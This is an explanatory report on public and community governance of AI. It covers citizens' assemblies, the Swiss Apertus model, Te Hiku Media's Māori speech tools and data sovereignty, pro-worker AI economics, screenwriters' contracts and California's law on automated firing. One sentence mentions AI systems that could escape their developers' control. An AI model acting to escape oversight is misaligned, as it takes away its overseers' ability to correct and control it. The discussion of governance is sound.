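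*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) divides the life of an AI system into stages, from framing the problem through training and deployment to retirement. The two companies had already decided what kind of system to build when they consulted the public about how a model should answer. Critics who object that company leaders have no mandate care most about the decision of what to build.

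A citizens' assembly could recommend whether governments should allow companies to develop superintelligence, after hearing from people who fear it could cause human extinction, people who think it is impossible and people who expect great benefits from it. The Statement on Superintelligence demands "strong public buy-in", and an assembly would test for that better than a poll that people answer in a minute. The organisers would have to let members add their own questions, since a choice between "fast" and "careful" development would leave out people who want no development at all. Members could decide how much risk was acceptable and who should bear the burden of proof, though they couldn't settle whether a system was safe.

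### Who is missing

A group can perfectly represent one population and still leave out other people the system affects. The public constitution came from American adults, but people in many countries use Claude. OpenAI's participants lived in 19 countries, but they all had to read English. A system can also affect people who never use it, such as the workers who label its training data or people applying for jobs with employers that rely on it.

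Random selection gives small groups few seats. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have four or five members in an assembly of 447, and they might all sit at different tables. Organisers can reserve extra places for the people most affected, but they then have to decide who those people are. The Taiwanese organisers formed separate groups for digital professionals but not for victims of fraud.

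Which people should set a rule depends on its purpose. A sample of a chatbot's users may be enough to decide its tone. When software assesses disabled people's benefits, the people claiming those benefits know things that a random sample of taxpayers doesn't. The relevant public for a superintelligence that could endanger everyone would be the whole world, and nobody has much experience of holding an assembly on that scale.

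### Whether anyone has to listen

Anthropic and OpenAI could both ignore the public's recommendations. Anthropic took one principle from a list of 95 ideas, about half of which resembled what it already had. OpenAI says one of its main aims was to increase the legitimacy of its decisions about how its models behave. A consultation can do that even if the company changes little in response, because people may trust rules more if they believe the public helped write them.

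The exercises still have some value because both organisations published their participants' contributions, which lets outsiders compare what people asked for with what the company did. But this comparison can at most embarrass a company that departs from the public's wishes without a good reason, and a company under commercial pressure may tolerate some embarrassment.

A legislature could give an assembly more power without letting a few hundred unelected people make law. It could require developers to answer each recommendation in public within a fixed time, as Irish governments do, and let a regulator decide whether their reasons were adequate. It could also forbid the release of certain systems until an assembly had considered them and elected representatives had voted on its advice. A company could still object that a rule was dangerous or impossible to carry out, but it would no longer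 decide whether its own objection was valid.

These powers would apply only in places covered by the law, so decisions about the most dangerous systems would also need an international agreement. A national law may be enough for a chatbot's rules or a platform's advertisements, because a company that wants to do business in a country has to obey its courts.

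## AI owned and governed by publics and communities

Public AI means models and computing resources that public bodies own, fund or govern for public purposes. The main argument for it, and for similar projects run by communities, is that a company that consults citizens about its chatbot still decides whether to follow their advice, while a university, government or tribe that owns its system doesn't need the company's agreement.

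### What ownership controls

An AI system needs data, computing power, a model and a service through which people use the model. A group can own any of these without owning the others.

| What the group owns | What it can decide | What it still can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Who may use the data, and for what | Models that others train on copies taken without permission |
| Computing power | Whose projects run, and for how long | The price and supply of chips |
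| A model | What text the model learns from, and when a version is good enough to release | What strangers do with copies, if the model is open |
| A service | The price, the model's standing instructions, and whether to store conversations | The model underneath, if somebody else can withdraw it |

A health ministry that owns its patient records can refuse to share them with an AI company, but if it rents that company's chatbot for its hospitals, the company can still raise the price or change how the chatbot answers.

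Public ownership doesn't guarantee that the public governs. A national laboratory can be as remote from ordinary people as a company is, though it could ask a citizens' assembly to set its priorities.

### Apertus, a Swiss public model

Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. According to Swisscom (2025), CSCS contributed over 10 million GPU hours to Apertus and related models (a GPU hour is one hour's use of one of the chips that train AI). Swisscom, a telephone company majority-owned by the Swiss state, and the board that oversees the two universities also provided funding.

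In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe two versions of their language model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained both on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. Training the larger version took roughly 6.7 × 10²⁴ computing operations, about a fifteenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

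The Apertus team's data rules are stricter than most. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated collectors to stay away. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect a page, so a later objection doesn't remove pages already collected. The Apertus team checked the largest sites' files as of January 2025 and deleted everything from sites that blocked AI collectors by then, including pages saved as early as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. The team also replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders.

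To stop the model from repeating its training data word for word, the team hid about 2% of the tokens from the training process, so that the model rarely learned a whole passage. They tested this by planting extracts from old books in the data up to 128 times. The method mostly worked, but it failed for some books that also appeared elsewhere on the web with slightly different spacing, because it hid different tokens in each copy.

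Under these rules, the team still took silence as permission. It considered a site's text usable if the site had no robots.txt file or had gone offline, even though a person who has never heard of AI collectors has not agreed to anything.

Apertus is unusually open. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are "open-weight" models, meaning anyone can download the finished parameters but not the training data. The Apertus team published its parameters along with its code, intermediate versions and the tools for rebuilding its training data, so outsiders can check whether the team followed its own rules. They can't do this with ChatGPT or Claude.

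### How well Apertus works

The table shows the scores, in per cent, that Hernández-Cano and colleagues reported for the larger model and three others before any of them was trained to follow instructions. OLMo 2, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is also fully open.

| | General knowledge (MMLU) | Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | Common sense in several languages (XCOPA) | Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) |
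|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 65.2 | 57.0 | 69.8 | 60.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.9 | 50.6 | 60.1 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9 | 64.1 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.3 | 69.7 | 68.2 | 72.7 |

Apertus had the best score of all the models tested on XCOPA, and it beat every other fully open model on regional knowledge. But Alibaba's model scored higher on knowledge of Switzerland, where Apertus was developed. Openness alone doesn't explain the gap, because OLMo 2, which is also fully open and about half the size of Apertus, scored higher on general knowledge, although its developers didn't concentrate on languages other than English. Hernández-Cano and colleagues attribute some of Apertus's weakness in mathematics and programming to not yet having tried a kind of reinforcement learning that most of their rivals had used.

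An updated version, Apertus 1.5, appeared in July 2026. It can also process images and, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), take in four times as much text at once. Public AI runs a website where anyone can use the model.

Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reviewed the model's first year. People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but the project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of only about 70 outside deployments. He considers it a foundation for others to adapt and never meant it to rival ChatGPT. A Singaporean project, for example, has adapted it for Southeast Asian languages. The Zurich agency Liip tested it for a city information service but hadn't yet used it for any client. Liip found that version 1.5 gave more useful answers but still lagged behind commercial models in keeping to the sources it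 was given.

The most convincing use of Apertus is in the canton of Ticino, which translates official documents with it. The canton's migration office handles personal papers in several languages and has to keep them confidential. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* reports that a local company adapted the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version to translate these documents. The canton can run the model on its own premises, so no foreign company sees the documents.

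The public had only a small part in deciding how Apertus should behave. The team wrote a Swiss AI Charter with 11 principles, such as preventing harm and respecting people's autonomy, and asked people in a survey whether chatbots should follow them. Excluding neutral answers, about 97% on average said yes. Almost anyone would endorse principles this broad, so the survey is weak evidence of what people want when two principles conflict. An assembly could have worked through such conflicts before the team started training.

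### Time on public supercomputers

Apertus depended on Alps, a publicly owned supercomputer in Lugano. Most countries don't have a machine that size, and some share the cost of one. The European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027.

Researchers apply for time on EuroHPC's machines, and experts assess the applications. Under the EU's 2021 regulation, public-sector users pay nothing for the EU's share of the time, and small companies can also get time free of charge for innovation projects. Other commercial users must pay, and together they may use no more than a fifth of the EU's share.

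These rules let a public body favour a hospital's research over an advertising company's, whereas a commercial cloud would normally serve whoever paid. But a grant of computing time eventually ends, so it suits a team training a model better than one running a service day and night for years. CSCS has started to address this by running Apertus 1.5 continuously for Swiss academics (CSCS, 2026).

### Te Hiku Media and Māori speech

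Te Hiku Media is a Māori radio station and technology charity in the far north of New Zealand. RNZ describes it as collectively owned by five iwi, or tribes. It has archived its broadcasts since 1990, including many hours of speech by older people who grew up speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language. Few people could search these recordings without a transcript, and speech recognition software couldn't produce one because it was trained on other languages.

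In 2018 Te Hiku held a competition in which people read Māori sentences into an app. The Spinoff reports that the competition collected hundreds of hours of speech within ten days. People presumably contributed so readily because they knew the station and shared its aim of reviving the language.

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system's word error rate fell from 27% to 10% as Te Hiku expanded its training data from about 400 hours to 5,000 and adopted a newer design. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, so a 100-word news item would contain about ten errors instead of 27. An IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University (2026) gives a more recent accuracy of 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English.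 Te Hiku chose its own test recordings, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of other systems.

A disagreement over a new version of the model shows what ownership allowed Te Hiku to do. The new version made fewer errors overall than the old one and handled changes of speaker better. But Te Hiku's language specialists noticed that it no longer reliably transcribed a feature of their region's speech. Northern speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say "hakamua" for *whakamua*, which means "forward". The old version had spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes wrote "haka mua", which makes no sense.

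Te Hiku refused to release the system. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had taught it to write every "h" sound as "h". They solved the problem by adding about 90 hours of varied Māori speech and more than 500 hours of artificial recordings that switched between the two languages. The specialists had also found that the system confused two small words that begin sentences, but they were willing to release it anyway because the results were still grammatical.

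A company that judged the system only by its error rate would have released the version that worked worse for northern speakers. This supports community control more strongly than the accuracy figures do, because a large company could probably match those figures with enough data, but is less likely to employ people who would notice this mistake and have the authority to stop a release over it.

### What the licence forbids

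Te Hiku lets outsiders use its tools through an interface called Papa Reo, but only under a kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, licence. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, lists the uses it prohibits:

- surveillance and tracking
- building collections of Māori text or speech
- mining Māori data
- anything else that is inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty

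Anyone who wants access has to sign a legally binding agreement to these terms.

Te Hiku Media rejects the openness that the Apertus team is proudest of. Te Hiku's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* says this is because most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public goods. If Te Hiku published everything, a large company could use it to build a better product within months and sell it back to Māori, while few Māori groups could afford to build one themselves. The licence says that simply opening the tools would allow Māori to be "colonised digitally".

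The two policies also have different defaults. The Apertus team uses text unless its owner has objected, while Te Hiku expects people to ask first. A Māori website without the right robots.txt file could have ended up in the Swiss training data even if its owners would have refused permission. Neither policy suits every case, because Swiss taxpayers can still use Apertus after a stranger downloads it, and so lose little, whereas a small language community that gives away its recordings may lose its only bargaining power.

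However, a licence binds only the people who sign it, so a company that gathered Māori speech from online videos would not be bound by Te Hiku's. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. She concludes that Māori communities themselves may be the best defence against misuse.

### Indigenous data sovereignty

Privacy law mostly protects individuals. A company could get every member of a tribe to consent to the use of their genetic data and still learn things about the tribe that the tribe never agreed to reveal. Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to collectively govern data about them. Royal Society Te Apārangi bases Māori data sovereignty on the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi between Māori and the British Crown, which it interprets as guaranteeing Māori rights to data about Māori.

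Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network that O'Sullivan mentions, has campaigned for this right since 2015. Its principles include keeping Māori data in New Zealand whenever possible, so that another country's courts can't order its release. Its members also worked with Indigenous groups elsewhere on the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019:

- *Collective benefit:* The community should gain from the data as well as the people who analyse it.
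- *Authority to control:* The community decides how others may use the data.
- *Responsibility:* People who use the data must show how they are supporting the community.
- *Ethics:* The community's own view of harm and benefit counts at every stage.

Under the earlier FAIR principles, scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A tribe's health records could meet all four criteria without benefiting the tribe. The CARE principles also address who benefits from data and who makes decisions about it, but they are not binding on governments or companies.

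First Nations in Canada developed a more practical set of rules in 1998, after long experience with outside researchers who took information and gave little back. The rules are called OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession. Possession is the most distinctive of the four, because a community that physically holds its data doesn't have to rely on someone else's promise to protect it. The First Nations Information Governance Centre teaches these rules and runs a regional health survey that First Nations govern.

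Kukutai gives an example of what this kind of control can achieve. New Zealand's 2018 census missed nearly a third of Māori. The national tribal leaders' forum now has a data trust, Te Kāhui Raraunga, which runs a platform where tribes can see government figures about their own people. During the COVID-19 pandemic, tribes used it to find neighbourhoods where few Māori had been vaccinated and to direct their outreach there. Kukutai doesn't report how many more people got vaccinated because of this outreach. Most of the data still came from government agencies, so the tribes could access it but didn't fully possess it.

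### Public budgets and company spending

Public projects are tiny compared with those of the largest technology companies. After the companies' first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026.

Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform* reports that the New Zealand government granted Papa Reo $13 million over seven years. Even if that were in US dollars, which are worth more, the four companies would spend it in less than ten minutes. If a GPU hour cost $3 to rent, the 10 million hours that CSCS invested would be worth $30 million, or about 22 minutes of the companies' spending. EuroHPC's seven-year budget would cover roughly four days of it.

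The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between Apertus and the companies, but no plausible correction would close it. The companies' figure includes warehouses and computers they rent to other businesses, and much of the equipment serves existing users instead of training new models. It also covers four companies that sell to most of the world.

Whether this matters depends on what people want a public model to do. Some tasks only require a model to meet a fixed standard. If a model translates residence permits accurately today, it will still do so next year, however good the newest model has become. Transcribing old broadcasts, pronouncing place names and searching council minutes are similar. The Swiss newsroom Bajour already uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliamentary debates, according to CSCS. A public body with a small budget can reasonably own models for work like this.

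For other tasks, a model has to be about as good as an opponent's. A hospital defending its network needs tools that match the attacker's, and a tenant's lawyer with an old model may lose to a landlord's lawyer with a new one. Scientists also need frontier models, the most capable available, to work on problems that no current model can solve. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, the company that adapted Apertus for Ticino, told Swissinfo that the model isn't yet as good as other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. His colleague Federico Magnolfi estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched.

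Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, replies that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". That answer is fair where the model is used for translation, but it also means that Apertus gives Swiss citizens no control over the systems most likely to change the economy or escape their developers' control. A state that wanted such control would have to regulate the companies or join other states in building something much larger. Public projects can help with regulation by training people outside the companies who know how to build a large model and can tell when a company's excuses are implausible.

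Even modest projects have to compete for resources. Lavrovsky acknowledges some debate over Apertus's share of public computing time, which other scientists could have used.

### Depending on companies and on the state

Public and community projects still rely on the industry they want to escape. The Apertus team trained its model on Alps, using some of its more than 10,000 graphics chips from the American company Nvidia. Te Hiku replaced a speech recognition design from Mozilla, a non-profit, with Nvidia's version of a different design, and Lee promotes the result on Nvidia's blog in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. When the Apertus team trained its model to follow the Swiss AI Charter, it used a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to judge how well each answer followed the charter.

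Some forms of this dependence are worse than others. Nvidia can refuse to sell Switzerland new chips, but it can't easily stop Alps from running the ones it has, and the team can keep using software it has already downloaded. A canton that rents a commercial chatbot could lose it overnight. Defenders can argue that ownership gives the owners time to react, even if it doesn't make them independent.

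A newer Māori-led project relies partly on corporate gifts. Researchers at the University of Waikato have built an artificial voice that speaks the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect, so that young people don't hear only a standard form of the language. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (2026) reports that an unexpected award from Google paid for much of the work. Google attached no conditions, and Te Taka Keegan, who supervised the project, could keep control of the voice. He also found a Wellington company to donate hosting and computing power, but only for a year, according to Telkom University. Such gifts can start a project, but keeping the voice available will require continued funding.

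The state is the obvious alternative, but government policy can change. Te Ao Māori News' *Uhi Tai te reo Māori symposium highlights support despite government policy pushback* (2026) describes how New Zealand's government has given English more prominence in official communications since late 2023. Supporters of the change say it makes public services clearer, while critics say it undermines the revival of the Māori language. Taiuru (2025) points out that the government's AI strategy mentions neither the treaty nor the principles of Māori data sovereignty. Te Hiku's seven-year grant began in 2020 and is due to run out around 2027, in a less friendly political climate.

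The state can also capture public AI more directly. A government that owned the only public chatbot could instruct it to play down a scandal. Publishing the model's parameters and training data makes that harder to hide and gives others a copy they can run without the government's instructions, which is one of the best arguments for the Swiss approach. Te Hiku has some protection because the tribes own the organisation and its tools. The state can stop funding it, but paying for the software doesn't entitle the state to the recordings unless the grant or a law allows it.

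### Who speaks for the community

A community that wants to control its data needs someone to approve or refuse requests on its behalf. Māori make up about 17% of New Zealand's population and belong to many tribes and smaller kin groups, which don't always agree. In *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, Taiuru (2021) argues that the debate has typically ignored traditional Māori ideas of ownership and relied on European ones. He proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's.

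In 2026 Google worked with the Māori Language Commission, a state body, to improve how Google Maps pronounces the names of towns. According to Te Ao Māori News' *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (2026), the commission will be the first guardian of the list of Māori words, and a group of interested parties will share that role in the long term. Dealing with one national body is convenient for a company, but northern speakers might not have trusted such a body to delay a product over how they pronounce "wh".

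Defenders of data sovereignty don't claim that one organisation can speak for all Māori. Te Hiku's licence leaves guardianship of a recording with whoever submitted it. The Waikato researchers designed their voice as a template that other tribes could adapt to their own dialects. Kukutai also describes digital labels that communities can attach to biological samples and cultural records, including one for material in which several communities have rights.

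These arrangements keep decisions close to the people they affect, but they don't settle a dispute when two groups claim the same recording, or when a speaker's grandchildren want to publish it and the tribe refuses. Courts and elections sometimes fail to settle such disputes fairly too. When a licence names its guardian, people at least know whom to challenge, which they usually don't when a company collects their words from the web.

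## AI designed with workers

Most people who use AI at work use systems that their employer chose and bought. These systems may do part of their job, help them do it better, or record how fast they do it. Public ownership doesn't determine which of these happens, because a public hospital can replace its interpreters with software as easily as a private one can. Some economists and trade unions therefore focus on how employers choose and use AI.

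In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology *pro-worker* if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They illustrate the idea with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics.

The first tool shows an untrained person which screw to turn, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's training. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose rare faults, but it also lets beginners do work once reserved for veterans, who then face more competition. Only the third is clearly pro-worker. It teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which hardly anybody does yet, so it creates demand for new expertise without devaluing anyone else's.

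The paper sorts technologies into five types.

| Type | Example | Effect on the value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their present tasks | An electric cable stripper replaces a manual one | Could go either way |
| Makes machines better at their present tasks | A faster electric cable stripper | Could go either way |
| Automates tasks | A robot that installs cables | Falls |
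| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | A clip-on sensor that measures blood oxygen without a blood test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |
| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks, which need specialist installers | Rises |

Scarcity explains most of these effects. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but controllers earn about three and a half times as much because their training takes years. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that companies invest too little in the alternative to automation, but they don't oppose automation itself, which can make goods cheaper and safer.

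### Labour's share in the task model

Their argument relies on a model that Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo published in 2018. Autor (2026), in *Skills, Tasks, and Technologies (Part 1)*, a set of lecture slides, presents a simple version. Imagine all the tasks in an economy arranged along a line from N − 1 to N, with the tasks that suit machines best at the start and those that suit people best at the end. Machines do every task below a point called I, and people do the rest. Then:

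labour's share of income = N − I

| | N | I | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Machines take over more tasks | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| New tasks appear | 1.05 | 0.5 | 55% |

The line always has length 1, so new tasks replace the oldest ones. In the last row, tasks run from 0.05 to 1.05. For labour's share to return to 60%, N would have to reach 1.1, which means adding new tasks as fast as machines took over old ones.

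The formula is this simple because of several assumptions:

- Every task receives the same share of total spending, however cheap it becomes.
- Machines can't do any task above I, and people are the cheaper choice for new tasks.
- All workers are interchangeable, and the numbers of workers and machines are fixed.
- Competition sets pay, so nobody earns more than they add to output.

The assumption that workers are interchangeable is especially unrealistic, because a typist who loses her job can't simply become a data scientist. A fuller version in the same slides divides workers into three skill levels.

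Wages can rise even when labour's share of income falls. The average wage is labour's share multiplied by output per worker, so if the share falls from 60% to 50%, wages still rise if output per worker grows by more than 20%. Wages fall with what Autor calls "so-so" technologies, which are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace and so hardly raise output.

The model fits some of the history. Acemoglu and colleagues report that labour's share of income rose in the United States during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, despite extensive automation. By 2018, more than six in ten American workers had jobs in specialties that didn't exist in 1940. But labour's share of the value added in manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) attributes slower employment growth over the previous three decades to faster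 displacement, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

New tasks also don't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. After 1980, automation mainly displaced factory and office workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required a degree.

### Why companies favour replacement

Acemoglu and colleagues think many companies have incentives not to buy pro-worker tools, even when the tools would make workers more productive. Suppose a company produces $100 million of value a year, of which skilled workers get $60 million because it can't easily replace them. If a machine reduced the total to $95 million but let the company cut the wage bill to $45 million, the owners would get $50 million instead of $40 million, so they would gain by choosing the less productive technology.

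Developers have their own reasons to favour automation. The leading AI companies already know how to build and sell automation software, and start-ups often build what those companies might want to buy. The paper also cites the field's pursuit of AGI as a cause, since a company that expects soon to replace nearly all human work has little reason to build tools for workers. However, it acknowledges that there are no authoritative figures on investment in each kind of AI, so its claim that replacement dominates rests on anecdotes and informal judgement.

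It makes nine proposals for the United States:

- Use public spending on health care and education to encourage tools that support staff.
- Hire more AI experts in government.
- Fund research into how people and AI can work together.
- Award public money through competitions with prizes.
- Tax hiring and training no more heavily than equipment and software.
- Enforce competition law against dominant AI companies.
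- Give workers a say in how AI is developed and used.
- Give people legal rights over their expertise when companies use it to train AI.
- Relax licensing rules, so that nurse practitioners with good tools can do some of a doctor's work.

The first proposal could have the most influence, because government programmes pay for 43% of American health spending and public money covers 92% of school spending. After a 2009 law gave hospitals incentives to adopt electronic records, adoption rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. But a government can spread a technology quickly without making it good for the people who use it, and many doctors now complain about the hours they spend entering data.

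The last proposal would help nurses partly at doctors' expense, so by the paper's classification its effect on workers is ambiguous. The paper says little about how workers would get a say, and its definition of pro-worker AI doesn't require one, so an employer could introduce a tool that met the definition without consulting workers.

### Evidence from workplaces

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced and skilled hardly improved. The researchers think the assistant spread the best agents' methods. This helps beginners, but the best agents helped train a tool that made their own skill less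 scarce.

A Chinese delivery platform produced a clearer gain for couriers with hearing impairments, who were at a disadvantage because couriers have to phone customers to get into buildings. In 2024 the platform added a tool that turned their text into speech and customers' speech into text. According to a study by Chen and colleagues that Acemoglu and colleagues summarise, these couriers had received worse reviews than others with similar experience. With the tool, they caught up with hearing couriers and then overtook them, probably because the couriers with hearing impairments tended to have worked on the platform longer.

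Similar technology can serve opposite purposes. A social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest that employs people with disabilities helped develop Empowerment Companion, which guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results by camera. Amazon's Flex app also tells delivery drivers what to do and checks on them, but Amazon uses it to monitor and dismiss them. According to the paper, the two probably differ little technically. The paper leaves open whether employers will eventually find Empowerment Companion more profitable as a means of control.

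These cases show that the design and use of AI affect what workers can do, but they don't show how many workers an employer will want. If each support agent resolves 14% more problems and the number of problems stays the same, the company needs about 12% fewer agents. Another of the paper's examples, Schneider Electric's assistant for electrical engineers, reportedly halved the time the engineers needed to write maintenance reports, but no data show what happened to their wages.

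Employment figures for young workers add to this concern. The 19% employment gap that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported for young workers in exposed jobs comes from an update to their 2025 study of American payroll records. The earlier study found that the declines were concentrated in jobs where people mainly used AI to automate tasks, with little sign of decline where they used it for assistance, as the task model would predict.

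Young people's employment fell in customer service, among other occupations, even though the assistant had helped novices most. Both findings can be true, because a company may hire fewer beginners once each one gets more done. Still, AI did not spread across occupations at random, and higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring may explain part of the gap. The update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", does not describe a general collapse in employment.

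### The Hollywood writers' contracts

Screenwriters had welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but AI threatened to devalue their storytelling skills. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI. Members then approved a new contract with 99% of the vote, according to Michigan Public (2023).

Under that contract, studios can't treat AI-generated text as a writer's work or as source material. This protects writers' pay as well as their pride, because rewriting a script usually pays less than creating one. Without the rule, a studio could generate a poor first draft and pay a writer the lower rate to fix it. A studio also can't make writers use AI, and must tell them if material it gives them came from AI. Writers may use AI themselves if the studio agrees.

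The WGA's 2023 contract didn't settle whether studios could use old scripts to train AI. The union's next contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, partly addresses this. According to the WGA, it keeps the 2023 protections and requires studios to give the union written notice if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system that generates new material. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers.

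A right to ask for a discussion is much weaker than a right to refuse or to be paid. But the union was bargaining during a slump in film and television work, and it prioritized rescuing its health fund. The WGA (2026) reports that members approved the result by 4,282 votes to 456.

### Algorithmic management and workers' data

*Algorithmic management* means using software to assign, monitor or evaluate work. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said their companies had at least one such tool, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. Some tools are intrusive. In Colombia, the call centre company Teleperformance has used cameras in employees' homes to detect whether they are eating at their desks or looking at a phone, and software that sends managers screenshots of suspected violations.

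Unions can bargain over how employers use data about workers. The Teamsters' contract with the delivery company UPS, for example, generally prevents the company from firing a driver based solely on location data, unless the driver has been dishonest. The driver can still have a supervisor check whether a flat tyre caused a long stop.

To bargain well, workers need to know what the software records and how it affects them. A driver on her own can't tell whether an app has cut her pay or she has just had a bad week. In a worker-run data trust, many drivers pool their records, and trustees who answer to them decide who may analyse the data. The analysts can then work out what drivers actually earn per hour, or whether the app treats some groups worse, and the union can take the results to the employer.

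Worker Info Exchange, a British non-profit, has worked towards such a trust by helping drivers for companies such as Uber request their data under privacy law. It also supported drivers who challenged automated dismissals in the Netherlands. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal sided with several of them and found that human involvement in Uber's decisions had been little more than symbolic.

Data trusts remain few and small. They depend on laws that let workers obtain their data, and on enough workers requesting it. A trust can show that an app is unfair, but workers still need a union, a court or a regulator to get it changed.

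### California's law on automated firing

California's "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, gives employees some of this protection without a union. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that from 1 July 2027 an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation. This could include attendance trackers and customer ratings.

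If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person has to corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee as chronically absent. If a reviewer finds she was on protected leave, the employer can't use the software's conclusion to punish her. An employer that relies primarily on the system to fire someone must tell them so in writing, and describe the data about them if they ask.

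The law doesn't define "primarily". An employer could claim that a score was only one of several considerations, and a dismissed worker might struggle to prove otherwise. A hurried reviewer could also approve whatever the software recommended, as the Dutch court thought had happened at Uber. Requiring corroborating evidence makes this harder, but much depends on how strictly the state's labour commissioner and prosecutors enforce the rule.

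Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using even innocuous tools. The earlier bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Dropping contractors excludes many of the people an app is most likely to dismiss, including Amazon Flex drivers.

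Two related laws take effect in January 2027. One forbids employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions, with an exception for safety. The other requires employers to state in mass layoff notices whether automation was a substantial cause, and which jobs and functions it replaced. Neither law stops employers from replacing staff with automation, but the state will publish summaries of these notices, which could give researchers better evidence of displacement if employers report the causes honestly.

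### Coverage and definitions

These arrangements reach few workers. Fewer than 5,000 writers voted on the 2026 contract, and only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union. The writers also had unusual power because they could stop production across an industry, while a translator who works alone for dozens of clients has much less.

A law or subsidy could reach more people, but it would need a usable definition of pro-worker AI. In *WTF is pro worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans writes that he doesn't know what the term means and, having read the paper he is discussing, isn't sure anyone does. He shares that paper's aim of spreading the benefits of technology more equally but objects to the category of pro-worker AI.

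The paper's own examples partly support him. It considers the American patent office's AI search tool pro-worker if examiners use it to make comparisons that were previously impossible, but perhaps not if they only work faster. An official inspecting the software couldn't tell which would happen. If the government subsidised tools that "augment" workers, nearly every developer would claim to sell one, and an employer could collect the subsidy and then use the tool to cut staff.

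Rules about what employers do are easier to write. A court can establish whether a person reviewed a dismissal or a studio disclosed an AI-generated draft. Such rules protect workers from particular abuses, but they don't create the new tasks the economists want.

### If machines can do the new tasks too

More capable AI would be a bigger problem for the new-task remedy. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI is better suited to collaboration than to automation because it is unreliable. An automated system has to be right almost every time, whereas a doctor can benefit from an adviser that is sometimes wrong. They consider AGI distant and think it foolish to plan as if its arrival were certain. That is sensible while the future is unclear, but their case for collaboration weakens as AI makes fewer mistakes.

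In the task model, new tasks help workers only if people do them. Suppose labour's share has fallen to 50%, with N at 1 and I at 0.5. New tasks then raise N to 1.05, but machines immediately become capable of more tasks, which raises I to 0.55. Labour's share is still 50%. Autor warns that AI may eliminate old tasks faster than it creates new ones.

Wages could rise even if labour's share of income fell from 60% to 10%, provided output per worker grew more than sixfold. But workers would have less power over how employers treated them, because a strike matters less to a company that can do 90% of its tasks without them.

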